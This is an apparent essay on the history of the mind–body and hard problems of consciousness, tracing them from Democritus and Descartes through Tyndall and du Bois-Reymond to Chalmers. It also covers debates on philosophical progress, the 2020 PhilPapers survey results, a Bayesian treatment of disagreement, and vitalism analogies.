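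Democritus is much better evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had to admit that atoms could not explain the qualities of experience, and so declared those qualities unreal. This may go too far, because Aristotle's pupil Theophrastus reports that Democritus did explain tastes by the shapes of atoms, with round ones tasting sweet and angular ones sour. But Democritus saw that he had created a difficulty, because in a surviving fragment the senses accuse the mind of taking its evidence from them and then trying to overthrow them. Tartaglia makes nearly the same complaint about illusionists today. Democritus was also one of the few ancient thinkers who held that matter has no colour or taste of its own, which fits Feser's diagnosis better than it fits the usual date for the mechanical conception.

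The science journalist John Horgan, in Scientific American's *Who Invented the Mind–Body Problem?*, credits Socrates. In Plato's *Phaedo*, Socrates sits in prison and mocks anyone who would explain his being there by his bones and muscles. The true cause, he says, is that Athens condemned him and he thought it right to stay. This is a good point about explaining actions by reasons, but it has nothing to do with how anything feels, and someone could accept it without noticing any gap between C-fibres and pain.

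### From Descartes to du Bois-Reymond

Descartes used an example very like the stubbed toe. In the *Meditations* (1641) he describes how a violent motion in the nerves of the foot travels up the spine to the brain, where another motion gives the mind a sensation of pain in the foot. He says God could have made us so that the same motion in the brain produced a different sensation, but no other would have served so well to keep the body alive. This raises Levine's question about why C-fibre firing feels the way it does. Descartes saw that the motion itself doesn't determine the sensation, but this didn't leave him with a mystery, because he thought God had chosen which sensation it would produce.

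Descartes's critics pressed him on something else. In 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked him how a soul that takes up no space could move a body. Westphal (2016), in *The Mind–Body Problem*, presents this as a paradox. We believe that the mind is nonphysical, that the body is physical, and that the two interact, but also that nonphysical and physical things cannot interact.

Westphal calls the hard problem a "souped-up version" of the problem that Descartes and his critics raised in 1641. The two problems are different, though closely related. A physicalist can solve the older one by denying that the mind is nonphysical, but would still face Chalmers's question of why the brain's activity comes with experience.

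John Locke came closer to the modern explanatory gap in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690). He wrote that we cannot conceive how any size, shape or motion of particles could produce in us the idea of a colour, taste or sound, because "there is no conceivable connexion betwixt the one and the other". Like Levine in 1983, he drew no conclusion about what the mind is made of, and he allowed that God might have given some matter the power to think. But Locke found it just as hard to understand how the parts of a solid body hold together, or how one body passes its motion to another, whereas Levine and Chalmers find the gap remarkable because it does not appear elsewhere in nature.

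The most famous early image comes from Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who in 1714 asked his readers to imagine a machine whose structure made it think and perceive, enlarged until they could walk into it as they would into a mill. Inside they would find only parts pushing on other parts, and nothing to explain a perception. His claim was broader than the hard problem, though people often quote the passage as an early statement of it. Leibniz believed that many perceptions are unconscious, and he claimed that mechanism could not explain even those. He therefore denied that physical explanation could account for a good deal that Chalmers counts as easy.

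In the nineteenth century several scientists stated the gap in nearly its present form. T. H. Huxley wrote in 1866 that consciousness arising from irritated nervous tissue was as unaccountable as the djinn appearing when Aladdin rubbed his lamp. McGinn uses the sentence as the epigraph of his 1989 paper, but credits it to Huxley's grandson Julian. T. H. Huxley added that other ultimate facts of nature were just as unaccountable, which resembles the reply about the gravitational constant that Levine struggled to answer.

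Two years later the Irish physicist John Tyndall told a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science that the passage from the physics of the brain to the facts of consciousness was "unthinkable". He asked his audience to suppose that a right-handed spiral motion of the molecules in the brain always accompanied love, and a left-handed one hate. We would then know which way the molecules were turning when we loved someone, but we would be no nearer to knowing why that motion accompanied love.

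In 1872 the German physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond gave a lecture in Leipzig on the limits of natural knowledge. He argued that even if we knew the position and motion of every atom in the brain as exactly as astronomers know those of the planets, we still could not understand how these atoms feel pain, smell roses or see red. He concluded *ignorabimus*, "we shall not know". He was not a dualist, and he expected physiology to trace every mental event to its material conditions. He also suspected that our ignorance of how matter feels and our ignorance of what matter is might have the same source, an idea that Russellian monists later developed.

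These scientists differed from Descartes in what they thought matter could do, as well as in how much they knew about brains. Descartes argued in 1637 that no machine could use language flexibly enough to reply sensibly to whatever anyone said to it, so he thought even talking was beyond the power of matter. Tyndall and du Bois-Reymond granted that a finished science could explain everything the brain does, and then asked why experience should accompany it. People can ask Chalmers's question in that form only if they already expect the easy problems to have physical solutions.

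### Stoljar's argument that Descartes's problem is solved

Chalmers measures philosophical progress by whether experts come to agree over time, and many philosophers conclude that there has been little. Stoljar replies in *Is there Progress in Philosophy?* that they are mistaken because they treat a series of different problems as one. His main example is the mind–body problem as Descartes formulated it.

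Descartes thought matter was nothing more than extension, so that a stone was only its length, breadth and depth. His argument for dualism depended on this view. He claimed to understand thought and matter clearly enough to see that neither involved the other, and the claim about matter was plausible only because geometry had given him a clear understanding of extension. After his death, scientists and philosophers came to think that matter is something that fills space, not the space itself. What fills space is an open question, so nobody can now claim to understand matter as clearly as Descartes thought he did, and his argument fails. Perhaps consciousness cannot arise from extension alone, but that gives us no reason to think it cannot arise from matter. Nor does it show that consciousness is a basic feature of the world, since it could still depend on something other than extension.

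Stoljar puts the problem into a general form, as a clash between three claims:

- Every truth is a truth about extension or depends wholly on such truths.
- Truths about consciousness are neither.
- There are truths about consciousness.

The claim about extension limits what can be true, and Stoljar calls such a claim a boundary thesis. He thinks philosophers often solve problems by discovering that the boundary was in the wrong place. He gives David Hume's problem of induction as another example. Hume assumed that observing many green emeralds could make it reasonable to believe that all emeralds are green only if the conclusion followed logically from the observations. Philosophers have since given up that assumption, and with it Hume's reason for calling the belief irrational.

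Stoljar agrees that philosophers are still arguing about consciousness and materialism, but he calls the current dispute a successor problem, and he thinks that a solution can count as progress even if it leaves a successor. A historian who shows that the First World War caused the Second has achieved something, although people can now ask what caused the First. The history would be one of failure if today's problem were merely Descartes's problem in new words, but nobody now assumes, as Descartes did, that matter is extension.

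This relies on a distinction between topics and questions, which Stoljar also explains in a 2018 blog post for Oxford University Press. The relation between mind and body is a topic that has interested people in many periods and cultures, but the questions they ask about it depend on what they believe at the time. In 1960, for example, the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine asked how words could have meanings if behaviour must determine meaning and yet does not. Most philosophers now reject the assumption that behaviour must determine meaning, so they have answered Quine's question, though meaning remains a topic. Astronomers likewise return to the origin of the universe, and historians to the fall of Rome, without being accused of making no progress.

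Stoljar is right that a lasting topic does not prove a lasting failure. Ludwig's question about how mental and physical phenomena relate is so general that it does little more than name a topic. But some questions are narrower than a topic without being tied to a particular set of premises. Doctors once asked what in bad air gave people malaria. They answered that question, in Stoljar's sense, when they stopped blaming bad air. They had also been asking what causes malaria, and that question stayed open until they discovered the parasite and learned that mosquitoes spread it.

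Levine's question is more like the one about malaria. Leibniz had already rejected the identification of matter with extension when he described the mill, and du Bois-Reymond spoke of atoms and forces. Both still found something that no account of moving parts could explain. Giving up Descartes's premise defeated his argument for dualism but did not explain why a motion in the brain should hurt. Replacing "extension" with "structure and function" in Stoljar's three claims also produces something very like Chalmers's argument. Stoljar would recommend the same remedy, since he thinks we are ignorant of the relevant physical facts here too. Chalmers would answer that extension was one physicist's idea of matter, whereas every physical theory describes structure and change.

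### Slezak's reply to Stoljar

The Australian philosopher Peter Slezak answered Stoljar in 2018, in a paper with the same main title and the subtitle *The Case for Taking History Seriously*. He objected that Stoljar had avoided most of the historical evidence, and that controversies about the mind have persisted essentially unchanged since the seventeenth century. Slezak has long pointed to a dispute between the French philosophers Nicolas Malebranche and Antoine Arnauld. Malebranche held that when we see the sun, our mind directly perceives an idea of the sun rather than the sun itself. Arnauld objected that this turns ideas into little objects that someone inside would have to look at. Slezak considers this the same dispute that cognitive scientists have had since the 1970s about whether people who imagine a scene inspect something like a picture in the brain.

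The parallel is striking, and most of the later thinkers did not know they were repeating anyone. But it concerns how minds represent things, which is an easy problem in Chalmers's sense, so it does not show that the question about experience has stayed the same.

Arnauld provides a better example for Slezak's purpose. In his objections to the *Meditations*, he imagined a man who is certain that a triangle is right-angled but doubts Pythagoras's theorem. The man can conceive of the triangle without that relation between its sides, although no right-angled triangle could lack it. Arnauld argued that Descartes's ability to conceive of himself without a body likewise did not prove that he could exist without one. Type-B physicalists make this objection to the zombie argument, and neither side now mentions extension. In this case, the same argument and objection have lasted for almost four centuries,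 although Kripke's work on necessity has made both far more precise.

In *The mind-brain problem*, Slezak goes further, describing the problem of explaining the mind as essentially unchanged since Plato and Aristotle. His examples do not show that the hard problem is that old. On his account, Plato posited a separate mind to explain knowledge that goes beyond what the senses can supply, which is a question about a cognitive ability. Slezak reads Aristotle as treating the mind as an abstract condition of the body, a view close to functionalism. Scholars of Aristotle have resisted this kind of reading. According to the Bryn Mawr Classical Review, the leading article in one collection of essays calls it misguided to credit Aristotle with a solution to Descartes's problem. Christopher Green argues in *The thoroughly modern Aristotle* (1998) that calling him a functionalist is misleading.

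### Four ways of counting

How long philosophers have been failing therefore depends on what has to stay the same for the problem to be the same.

| Length of the record | Starting point | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| About 2,500 years | Anaxagoras and Democritus | The topic of how mind and matter are related |
| About 400 years | Descartes in 1641 | The question why a motion in the brain should produce one feeling and not another |
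| About 150 years | Tyndall in 1868 and du Bois-Reymond in 1872 | The question why there is experience at all, even if science can explain everything the brain does |
| About 30 years | Chalmers in 1995 | The name, and the division into easy and hard problems |

The shortest count, which dates the problem to Chalmers, is the easiest to reject. Du Bois-Reymond asked what physiologists would still not understand if they had complete knowledge of the brain, so Chalmers named and sharpened a question that scientists had put to large audiences more than a century earlier. The topic is 2,500 years old, but showing that the question is equally old would require a text that meets Tuominen's test. Democritus comes nearest so far, and since only fragments of his work survive, the lack of a clearer passage is weak evidence that he never wrote one.

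Historians might also find such a text outside Greece. The Cārvāka, a school of Indian materialists, compared consciousness to the power to intoxicate, which appears when ingredients ferment although none of them has it alone. Their Buddhist and Hindu opponents denied that matter could give rise to consciousness in this way. This dispute resembles the modern one more closely than anything in Aristotle does. The question would be the same if the opponents' complaint was about how experience feels, but not if they were defending a soul that passes from one life to the next.

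The choice between 400 years and 150 depends on whether anyone before Tyndall accepted that mechanism could explain all human behaviour and still found feeling unexplained. The obvious people to check are the eighteenth-century materialists, such as the French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie, who argued in 1747 that human beings are machines. If he or his critics separated explaining behaviour from explaining feeling in this way, Chalmers's question is more than a hundred years older than Tyndall's lecture. Otherwise, the question in its present form is about as old as experimental psychology.

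## What the lack of agreement among philosophers shows

Philosophers have been arguing about experience for at least 150 years, or 400 by some counts, without reaching agreement. Some people treat this as evidence that the explanatory gap is real, and others as evidence that something is wrong with the question. The strength of either inference depends on how much philosophers disagree and what they disagree about.

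### How philosophers divide

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports the second of two large polls of professional philosophers. The survey went to 7,685 people in philosophy departments, most of them in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 (23%) completed it in October and November 2020. Respondents had to answer 40 main questions and ten chosen at random from another 60, and could then answer the rest. The question of whether there is a hard problem of consciousness was one of the 60, and 999 people answered it.

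| Question | Answers in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Is there a hard problem of consciousness? | Yes 62.4%, no 29.8%, other 7.9% |
| Is the mind physical? | Physicalism 51.9%, non-physicalism 32.1%, other 15.9% |
| Which theory of consciousness is right? | Functionalism 33.0%, dualism 22.0%, identity theory 13.3%, panpsychism 7.5%, eliminativism 4.5%, other 22.7% |
| Are zombies possible? | Conceivable but not possible 36.5%, possible 24.4%, inconceivable 16.4%, other 22.5% |

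Identity theorists think that experiences are brain states, and eliminativists deny that consciousness as we usually conceive of it exists. The percentages leave out people who skipped a question or did not know enough about it. Some totals are slightly more than 100 because people could choose more than one answer.

About two philosophers accept a hard problem for every one who denies it, but accepting it does not always mean believing in a gap in nature. While 62% of respondents accepted a hard problem, only 32% rejected physicalism. Even if everyone who rejected physicalism or answered "other" about the mind also accepted a hard problem, they would make up only 48% of respondents. So at least 14% must be physicalists who think there is a hard problem, provided that the people who answered the two questions held similar views. The true share is probably much higher. Respondents also had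 to interpret the question for themselves. Someone could say yes because nobody can explain experience now, because nobody ever will, or because experience is not physical.

The zombie results are more precise, because they show which step of Chalmers's argument philosophers reject. About 16% reject the first step, that zombies are conceivable. Another 37% accept that step but deny that zombies are possible, which is the type-B physicalist's reply. Specialists in the philosophy of mind are somewhat more likely than other philosophers to find zombies inconceivable (27% against 20%, leaving out "other" answers) and to accept physicalism (67% against 61%). Bourget and Chalmers list no such difference on the hard problem itself.

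The 62% may not represent the profession exactly. People chose whether to take part and whether to go beyond the compulsory questions, so those who answered may have been unusually interested in consciousness. To check this, Bourget and Chalmers looked only at people who met the question among their compulsory fifty, and weighted the answers to match the gender and specialisms of everyone they had written to. Including people who skipped the question, 55% say yes and 25% say no, which is much the same ratio. There may be other biases they could not measure, and they acknowledge that the survey leans heavily towards English-language, analytic philosophy.

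Support for physicalism was 56.5% in Bourget and Chalmers's first poll, in 2009, and 51.9% in 2020, but they warn against comparing the two figures directly. In 2020 they polled a much broader group, made it easier to endorse several answers, and left out people who had skipped the question. For a fair comparison, they selected 100 departments similar to those of 2009 and counted the answers as they had then.

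| Answer | 2009 | 2020, comparable departments |
|---|---|---|
| Physicalism about the mind | 56.5% | 57.4% |
| Non-physicalism | 27.1% | 25.8% |
| Zombies inconceivable | 16.0% | 13.1% |
| Zombies conceivable but not possible | 35.6% | 36.9% |
| Zombies possible | 23.3% | 19.9% |

The PhilPapers survey first included a question on the hard problem in 2020, so there is no trend to report. Opinion on physicalism hardly changed between 2009 and 2020. The chance that two randomly chosen philosophers who took a side would agree was 56% in 2009 and 57% in 2020, compared with 50% if they had chosen sides by tossing coins. Among people who answered both surveys, support for physicalism fell from 61.1% to 59.3%. Most changes in that group were under two points, which fits the common impression that philosophers rarely change their minds.

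### Chalmers on convergence

Eleven years is a short time in philosophy, but Chalmers (2014), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, argues that its failure has lasted much longer. He thinks philosophy obviously makes some progress, and asks why it makes less than the sciences do.

Chalmers measures progress by convergence, which happens when more philosophers agree on an answer at the end of a period than at the beginning. He counts only questions that philosophers considered big at the start of the period, because a question that everyone came to agree on would hardly still count as big. He calls convergence large if it matches what mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists achieved on their big questions in the same period, and he argues that philosophers have not converged on the truth to this extent.

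The words "on the truth" matter because a field could also converge on a mistake. If scientists had come to agree on falsehoods while philosophers moved a little way towards the truth, the lack of agreement in philosophy would not show that it had fallen behind the sciences. Chalmers considers this unlikely, and few people who trust the sciences would disagree.

Ideally one would compare polls of philosophers from 1809, 1909 and 2009 with polls of physicists from the same years. Nobody took such polls, so Chalmers compares two lists of problems. The first is the 23 problems that the mathematician David Hilbert set out in 1900. When Chalmers wrote, mathematicians had solved about ten of them outright and another seven in part. The second comes from Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of Russell's problems, and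 have come close on almost none.

The contrast is striking, but the two lists are of different kinds. Hilbert chose questions that he thought mathematicians could state precisely and settle by proof. Russell was introducing beginners to long-standing questions, and he remarked at the end of the book that people stop calling a subject philosophy once they can have definite knowledge of it. More generally, Maslen (2024) argues in *Does Philosophy Make Less Progress than Other Academic Fields?* that no measure for comparing the progress of whole fields, including Chalmers's, is objective, and that we should remain agnostic about whether philosophy lags behind. Her argument has less force against the claim that matters for the hard problem, which is only that philosophers have not agreed about consciousness.

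Chalmers allows that philosophers make progress in other ways. They understand the issues better than their predecessors did, and they agree on some smaller points, usually negative ones. His example, which he treats as a case of large convergence, is the rejection of the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. In 1963 the American philosopher Edmund Gettier described people whose justified beliefs are true only by luck, and who do not seem to have knowledge. Yet when Chalmers and Bourget asked philosophers about the analysis of knowledge in 2020, 24% chose justified true belief. Specialists in epistemology were less likely to choose it, but at least outside that field, philosophers agree even less than Chalmers supposed.

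Stoljar would say that the real progress consists in solving old problems, such as Descartes's, and moving on to their successors. Coliva and Doulas, in *Philosophical Progress, Skepticism, and Disagreement*, are not sure that this helps. They say that if people gave up Descartes's view of matter for empirical reasons, science deserves the credit.

### Why arguments fail to settle the matter

Mathematicians start from axioms that other mathematicians accept, and experimenters start from observations that others can repeat, so both can reach surprising conclusions that their colleagues have to accept. According to Chalmers, philosophers can rarely do this, because their arguments for surprising conclusions almost always include a premise that opponents can reject without giving up much else they believe. An opponent who dislikes the conclusion works backwards to that premise and rejects it.

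Dennett, Lewis and Nemirow, and the defenders of phenomenal concepts each denied something different in Jackson's argument about Mary. Each reply committed its supporters to a claim they might not have made before, but none of these claims was absurd enough to make them give up physicalism. Chalmers says that arguments of this kind lead to sophisticated disagreement. They eliminate crude versions of a view while refined versions survive, and he gives type-B physicalism with the phenomenal concept strategy as an example of a survivor.

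This describes how the disagreement continues but doesn't explain why philosophers lack premises that everyone must accept. Chalmers considers seven explanations.

| Explanation | Main idea | Chalmers's reservation |
|---|---|---|
| New disciplines | When people find a reliable method for a question, they stop calling it philosophy | Psychology became a separate field without settling the mind–body problem |
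| No objective truth | In some areas there is nothing for philosophers to agree on | This may be right about ethics, but hardly about everything |
| Verbal disputes | Philosophers use the same words in different senses | On questions such as the mind–body problem, a real dispute remains after they clarify their terms |
| Distance from data | Philosophical claims are remote from anything we can observe | So are many claims in physics and mathematics |
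| Sociology | Philosophers follow influential teachers, or win rewards for dissent | Much of this is true of scientists too |
| Psychology | Something about human minds stops us from seeing the answers | We still need to know what it is, and why it affects these questions |
| Evolution | Natural selection did not favour philosophical ability | Nor, it seems, did it favour ability in abstract mathematics |

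Chalmers thinks all seven explanations may be partly right but are incomplete even together. He compares the human mind to a key that does not fit the lock of philosophical questions. A full explanation would describe both the mind and what is distinctive about those questions.

Chalmers and Dennett disagree even about what a theory of consciousness has to explain, whereas astronomers with rival theories usually agree about what the telescope shows. Neither philosopher can therefore argue for his conclusion from premises the other accepts. This would explain why the dispute over the hard problem continues, but they would lack shared premises whichever of them was right.

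### Opposite conclusions from the same record

Goff, as quoted earlier, takes decades without consensus as a sign that there is something difficult about consciousness itself. Others blame philosophers. Francis Crick, in an interview with the psychologist Susan Blackmore published in 2005, said that philosophers often ask good questions but have "no techniques for getting the answers". He could not think of a problem that a philosopher had solved, and said that scientists had answered questions once regarded as philosophical, such as what an atom is.

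Crick was criticizing philosophers' methods; he called their questions good and spent his last decades working on the neural basis of consciousness. People sometimes cite his verdict against the hard problem, but if he was right, the long disagreement shows only that the wrong people were working on an ordinary scientific problem. The experimental philosophers Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood (2012) accept much of his verdict on the past hundred years or so of philosophy, and blame philosophers for giving up empirical methods in favour of intuition and conceptual analysis.

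Followers of Wittgenstein, such as Hacker, object to the question itself. Paul Horwich, in a 2012 book on Wittgenstein, argues that philosophical problems come from misunderstanding the language in which we state them, and he counts more than two thousand years of failure to solve them as evidence. But we would expect the same failure if the problems were merely very hard.

McGinn is more cautious than many people on either side about what philosophers' failure to solve the problem shows. He argues that human minds are closed to the answer, but he treats the failure as only suggestive and rests his case on other arguments, because the failure could have other explanations. The solution may be just round the corner, it may have to wait until the physical sciences are complete, or it may need some future Einstein to restructure the problem. We may also be like five-year-olds trying to understand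 relativity, but McGinn says that this is so far only a possibility.

van Inwagen (2009), in *Metaphysics*, gives a reason to take the comparison with children seriously. He asks readers to pretend that IQ tests measure the ability to do metaphysics. A species with an average IQ of 60 clearly could not solve its problems, and one with an average of 160 would be better placed than we are. Why, then, should the level that a species needs be 90 or 95, just low enough for us, instead of 130, 170 or 250? Van Inwagen includes the question of how thought and feeling are possible among those that may be beyond us. He concludes that if they are, we should not find it astonishing.

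This conclusion is conditional and modest, but Chalmers reports a stronger version. The lack of progress so far suggests that we are not far above the level of intelligence needed to answer philosophical questions, and it would be a coincidence if we were only just at that level, so we are probably below it. He replies that we already know of many such coincidences, because humans are only just clever enough for a vast range of questions in science and mathematics, which we have answered slowly and with great effort. He suggests that we may have crossed a threshold beyond which a great many questions come within reach over time, and he sees no strong reason to think that philosophical questions are or are not among them.

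The reply weakens the claim of coincidence. However, Chalmers treats McGinn and van Inwagen as making the same point, that humans are not clever enough, whereas McGinn blames the way we form concepts. Chalmers suggests that if we fall short, we could improve our own intelligence or build artificial minds that surpass us and could answer the questions. That would remedy van Inwagen's problem, but it would remedy McGinn's only if the new minds also formed concepts differently.

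### Putting numbers on the evidence

We can use Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, to work out how much the long disagreement should change anyone's view. Each hypothesis starts with a probability, called its prior. We multiply each prior by the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, and then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

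Take four hypotheses:

- **Non-physical gap:** experience is not physical, so no physical account can explain it.
- **Gap in understanding:** experience is physical, but our minds or concepts keep us from seeing how.
- **Artefact:** philosophers created the problem, or introspection misleads us into believing in it.
- **Ordinary problem:** scientists can explain experience but have not done so yet.

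The probabilities below are unmeasured and illustrative, and they serve to show which choices of value make a difference. Suppose each hypothesis has a prior of 0.25. If there were a gap of either kind, long disagreement would be very likely, say 0.9. If the problem were an artefact, disagreement would be nearly as likely, say 0.8, because some philosophers would see through the mistake and others would not. If the problem were an ordinary one, disagreement would be less likely, say 0.4, since scientists would have had a fair chance of solving it by now.

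Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.225 for each of the two gaps, 0.2 for the artefact and 0.1 for the ordinary problem. Dividing each by their sum, 0.75, gives revised probabilities of 0.30, 0.30, 0.27 and 0.13. The disagreement has roughly halved the probability of an ordinary problem, but it has only moved the odds between a non-physical gap and an artefact from even to nine to eight. On these numbers, the disagreement is weak evidence about whether philosophers invented the problem, and a confident answer either way needs other evidence.

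| Assumptions | Non-physical gap | Gap in understanding | Artefact | Ordinary problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal priors, likelihoods as above | 30% | 30% | 27% | 13% |
| A dualist's priors: 60%, 10%, 10%, 20% | 68% | 11% | 10% | 10% |
| An illusionist's priors: 10%, 10%, 60%, 20% | 12% | 12% | 65% | 11% |
| Equal priors, likelihood for artefact cut to 0.5 | 33% | 33% | 19% | 15% |
| Equal priors, likelihood for ordinary problem raised to 0.9 | 26% | 26% | 23% | 26% |

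The dualist and the illusionist both start out 60% confident in their own views, and both become more confident after looking at the same record. Each correctly lowers the probability that the problem is an ordinary one, and most of that lost probability goes to the view they already favoured. This may be how Goff and Horwich can both find support in the same history.

Someone might cut the likelihood for the artefact hypothesis to 0.5, arguing that clever people usually expose a mistake sooner or later. How reasonable this is depends on the mistake. If the mistake is a misuse of words, as Hacker thinks, people should lose interest in the question once someone explains the misuse to them. Philosophers have offered such explanations since the middle of the twentieth century, and many readers have understood them and kept asking the question. This is some evidence against Hacker but hardly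 any against Frankish, who expects the illusion to persist in people who know about it.

The result depends most on the 0.4 for an ordinary problem, which is probably too low. Fermat's Last Theorem was an ordinary problem, though a very hard one, and it stood open for more than 350 years before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. Tyndall asked his question only in 1868. People argued about whether matter consists of atoms from the time of Democritus until the early twentieth century, when experiments convinced most of the remaining sceptics. If the likelihood is 0.9 instead, the disagreement provides almost no evidence, as the last row of the table shows.

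Philosophers disagree about nearly everything that they still count as philosophy, and Horwich explains all of this disagreement in the same way. In the 2020 survey, 59% of respondents thought that we can have free will even if earlier events determine our actions, 19% believed in a free will that determinism would rule out, and 11% thought we have none. 80% held that the external world exists and that we can know about it, but when Bourget and Chalmers asked for the best reply to a sceptic who doubts this, no reply attracted more than 23%. If long disagreement were good evidence that experience is not physical, it should also be good evidence for an equally dramatic conclusion about tables and chairs. The more likely explanation is that philosophers lack a method that compels agreement on any of these subjects. They would then disagree about consciousness whichever of the four hypotheses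 was true.

### Disagreement between equals

The record might still give individual philosophers a reason to be less sure of their own views. Coliva and Doulas separate this worry from the one about convergence, which is that a field looks like an unreliable way of finding the truth if it does not converge, whatever any one member believes. The worry for individuals is about what a person should do when they discover that an epistemic peer, someone equally intelligent, well informed, competent and unbiased, disagrees with them. If two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill and get different answers, each should be less sure until they have checked.

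People who take a conciliatory view think that philosophers, too, should become less confident when their peers disagree with them. Van Inwagen, who has felt drawn to this view, asked in 1994 how he could go on believing that free will is incompatible with determinism when David Lewis, a very able philosopher, understood every argument he could offer and still rejected the belief. If philosophers ought to suspend judgement whenever a peer disagrees, and peers disagree about nearly every philosophical view, then most philosophers are irrational to believe the views they defend.

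The opposing view, which Coliva and Doulas call steadfast, is that it is sometimes reasonable to keep a belief when others disagree. If I reasoned correctly and you did not, that is a difference between us, even if we are usually equally reliable. Defenders of the steadfast view say that conciliatory thinkers overlook this difference by assuming from the start that both parties have judged the evidence equally well. Coliva and Doulas lean towards the conciliatory view. A well-known difficulty for that view is that many able philosophers reject it, so by its own standard its supporters should not be very confident in it.

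Chalmers uses consciousness as an example of a belief that disagreement from peers would not undermine. He says that no matter how many of them denied that consciousness exists, he would still know that he was conscious and could use this as a premise. He grants that a community whose experts disagree about an answer does not collectively know it, even if some of its members do.

Chalmers's example of a belief that peers cannot shake is less secure than it looks. Dennett and Frankish agree that people are awake, notice things and feel pain when they stub their toes, in the sense that matters to a doctor. They deny that anything is left to explain once we have explained what the pain does. So the belief is either one they share or the one in dispute. If it is the one in dispute, Chalmers has to say that he knows it through direct acquaintance with his experience. But on his view Dennett also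 had experiences and was acquainted with them in the same way, and Dennett drew the opposite conclusion after a lifetime of thinking about it. So acquaintance does not guarantee that a careful person will agree with Chalmers.

On Frankish's illusionist view, the mechanisms that make Chalmers so certain also operate in Frankish, and there is no neutral way to check which of them has properly accounted for the influence of those mechanisms. It seems reasonable for both to lose some confidence, most in the steps that need long argument, such as inferring what is possible from what we can conceive, and least in the fact that a stubbed toe hurts.

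They should not simply adopt the proportions in the survey, however. Bourget and Chalmers do not claim that the majority view is a guide to the truth, and their example of philosophers of religion shows the danger of following specialists. Among those who took a side, 78% believe in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Studying the arguments may have persuaded some of them, but belief may also have led many to choose the subject. Similarly, specialists in the philosophy of cognitive science are less likely than others to accept a hard problem, perhaps because they know more about the brain or because people who see no hard problem enjoy cognitive science more. The votes are also not independent, and agreement is weaker evidence when many philosophers learned a view from the same few teachers. Chalmers thinks that W. V. O. Quine's influence on graduate teaching helped make the distinction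 between truths of meaning and truths of fact unpopular for decades.

### What kind of agreement would count

A growing majority for one view would be weak evidence for it if the growth came only from younger philosophers replacing older ones, or from a change of fashion. William Lycan, whom Coliva and Doulas cite, suspects that most of the consensus philosophers do reach comes from fashion and careerism. The evidence would be stronger if people who had publicly argued for the opposite view changed their minds, if this happened in several countries and traditions at about the same time, and if they could explain why. Jackson changed his mind about Mary after publicly defending the argument, but he did so because of the difficulty of epiphenomenalism, and few dualists followed him.

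The four hypotheses also predict different patterns of agreement. If experience is an ordinary scientific problem, agreement should follow a particular discovery, as it did with atoms, and should spread first among people who understand the experiments. If type-B physicalists are right, many people might accept on causal grounds that pain is a brain state but still find this hard to believe. Illusionists should hope for a detailed theory of how introspection misleads us, after which people would still have the impression of a gap but no longer trust it. Dualists would expect more and more people to give up physicalism as scientists explained the remaining functions but not experience.

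The polls so far cannot distinguish these patterns. Support for physicalism barely changed in eleven years, and philosophers have been polled about the hard problem only once. A third survey would be more useful if it split the hard problem question into separate ones about whether science can explain experience now, whether it ever will, and whether experience is physical. It would also help to ask philosophers who changed their answers why they did.

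## What the successes of science show

Experiments eventually made scientists agree about atoms, and many physicalists expect experiments to settle the dispute about experience too. They argue from the record of science:

1. Life, heat and light once seemed impossible to explain in physical terms.
2. Scientists have since explained all three in physical terms.
3. Experience is like life, heat and light in the ways that matter.
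4. So scientists will probably explain experience in physical terms too.

The American philosopher John Searle has made this argument in books and lectures. LaPorte (2008), in *Might Overcoming the Explanatory Gap Be Like Overcoming Vitalism?*, quotes his remark about our bafflement over neurons and feelings: "We've been in this situation before in the history of science." Searle said that people once could not see how matter could be alive, but stopped being puzzled when biochemists learned enough about the mechanisms. McGill University's *When the History of Science Sheds Light on the Philosophy of Mind* makes a more guarded forecast. As scientists separate consciousness into its components, people may ask less and less often what it is, just as they now seldom ask what life is.

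An argument of this kind can only make its conclusion probable, and how probable depends mostly on the third premise.

### An imaginary vitalist and an imaginary critic of optics

Vitalists believed that living things depend on something besides ordinary physics and chemistry, such as a vital force. Dennett imagines a vitalist who argues about life the way Chalmers argues about consciousness. This vitalist agrees that biologists will one day explain reproduction, growth, metabolism, self-repair and immunity, which he calls the easy problems of life. He says the hard problem is explaining life itself, because he can imagine something that did all these things but wasn't alive. Dennett thinks we can only tell him, patiently, that he cannot imagine what he says he can.

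Paul Churchland invented a nineteenth-century philosopher who accepts the physics of electromagnetic waves but insists that it leaves out "luminescence". His arguments copy the ones about experience. He thinks that physics cannot capture the visibility of light, that a blind woman called Mary could know all the physics of light and still be missing something, and that we can conceive of a universe with all our electromagnetic waves in which everything is dark. Chalmers discusses this philosopher in his 1997 reply to critics.

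The Churchlands told a related story in 1990. A man in a dark room pumps a magnet up and down, which according to James Clerk Maxwell's theory sends out electromagnetic waves. The room stays dark, so a critic concludes that light cannot be electromagnetic waves. The critic is wrong because a hand moves the magnet far too slowly to make waves that an eye could detect.

These stories show that someone can be certain an explanation leaves something out and still be mistaken. They do not have to be true to show this, so it doesn't matter that Dennett's vitalist never existed. But the argument from the record of science works only if real people once thought about life or light as Chalmers thinks about experience, and turned out to be wrong.

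### What vitalists doubted

Chalmers doubts that many vitalists accepted that matter could perform the functions of living things and still asked why life came with them. He says their question was "How could a mere physical system perform these complex functions?" He makes a similar point about heat, saying that physicists explained what it does and sensibly left the feeling of warmth for later.

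Chalmers argues that the critic of optics whom Churchland imagines is also talking about experience. The critic's points about visibility, Mary's blindness and the dark universe all concern what it is like to see. If "luminescence" means something unrelated to seeing, nobody has any reason to believe in it.

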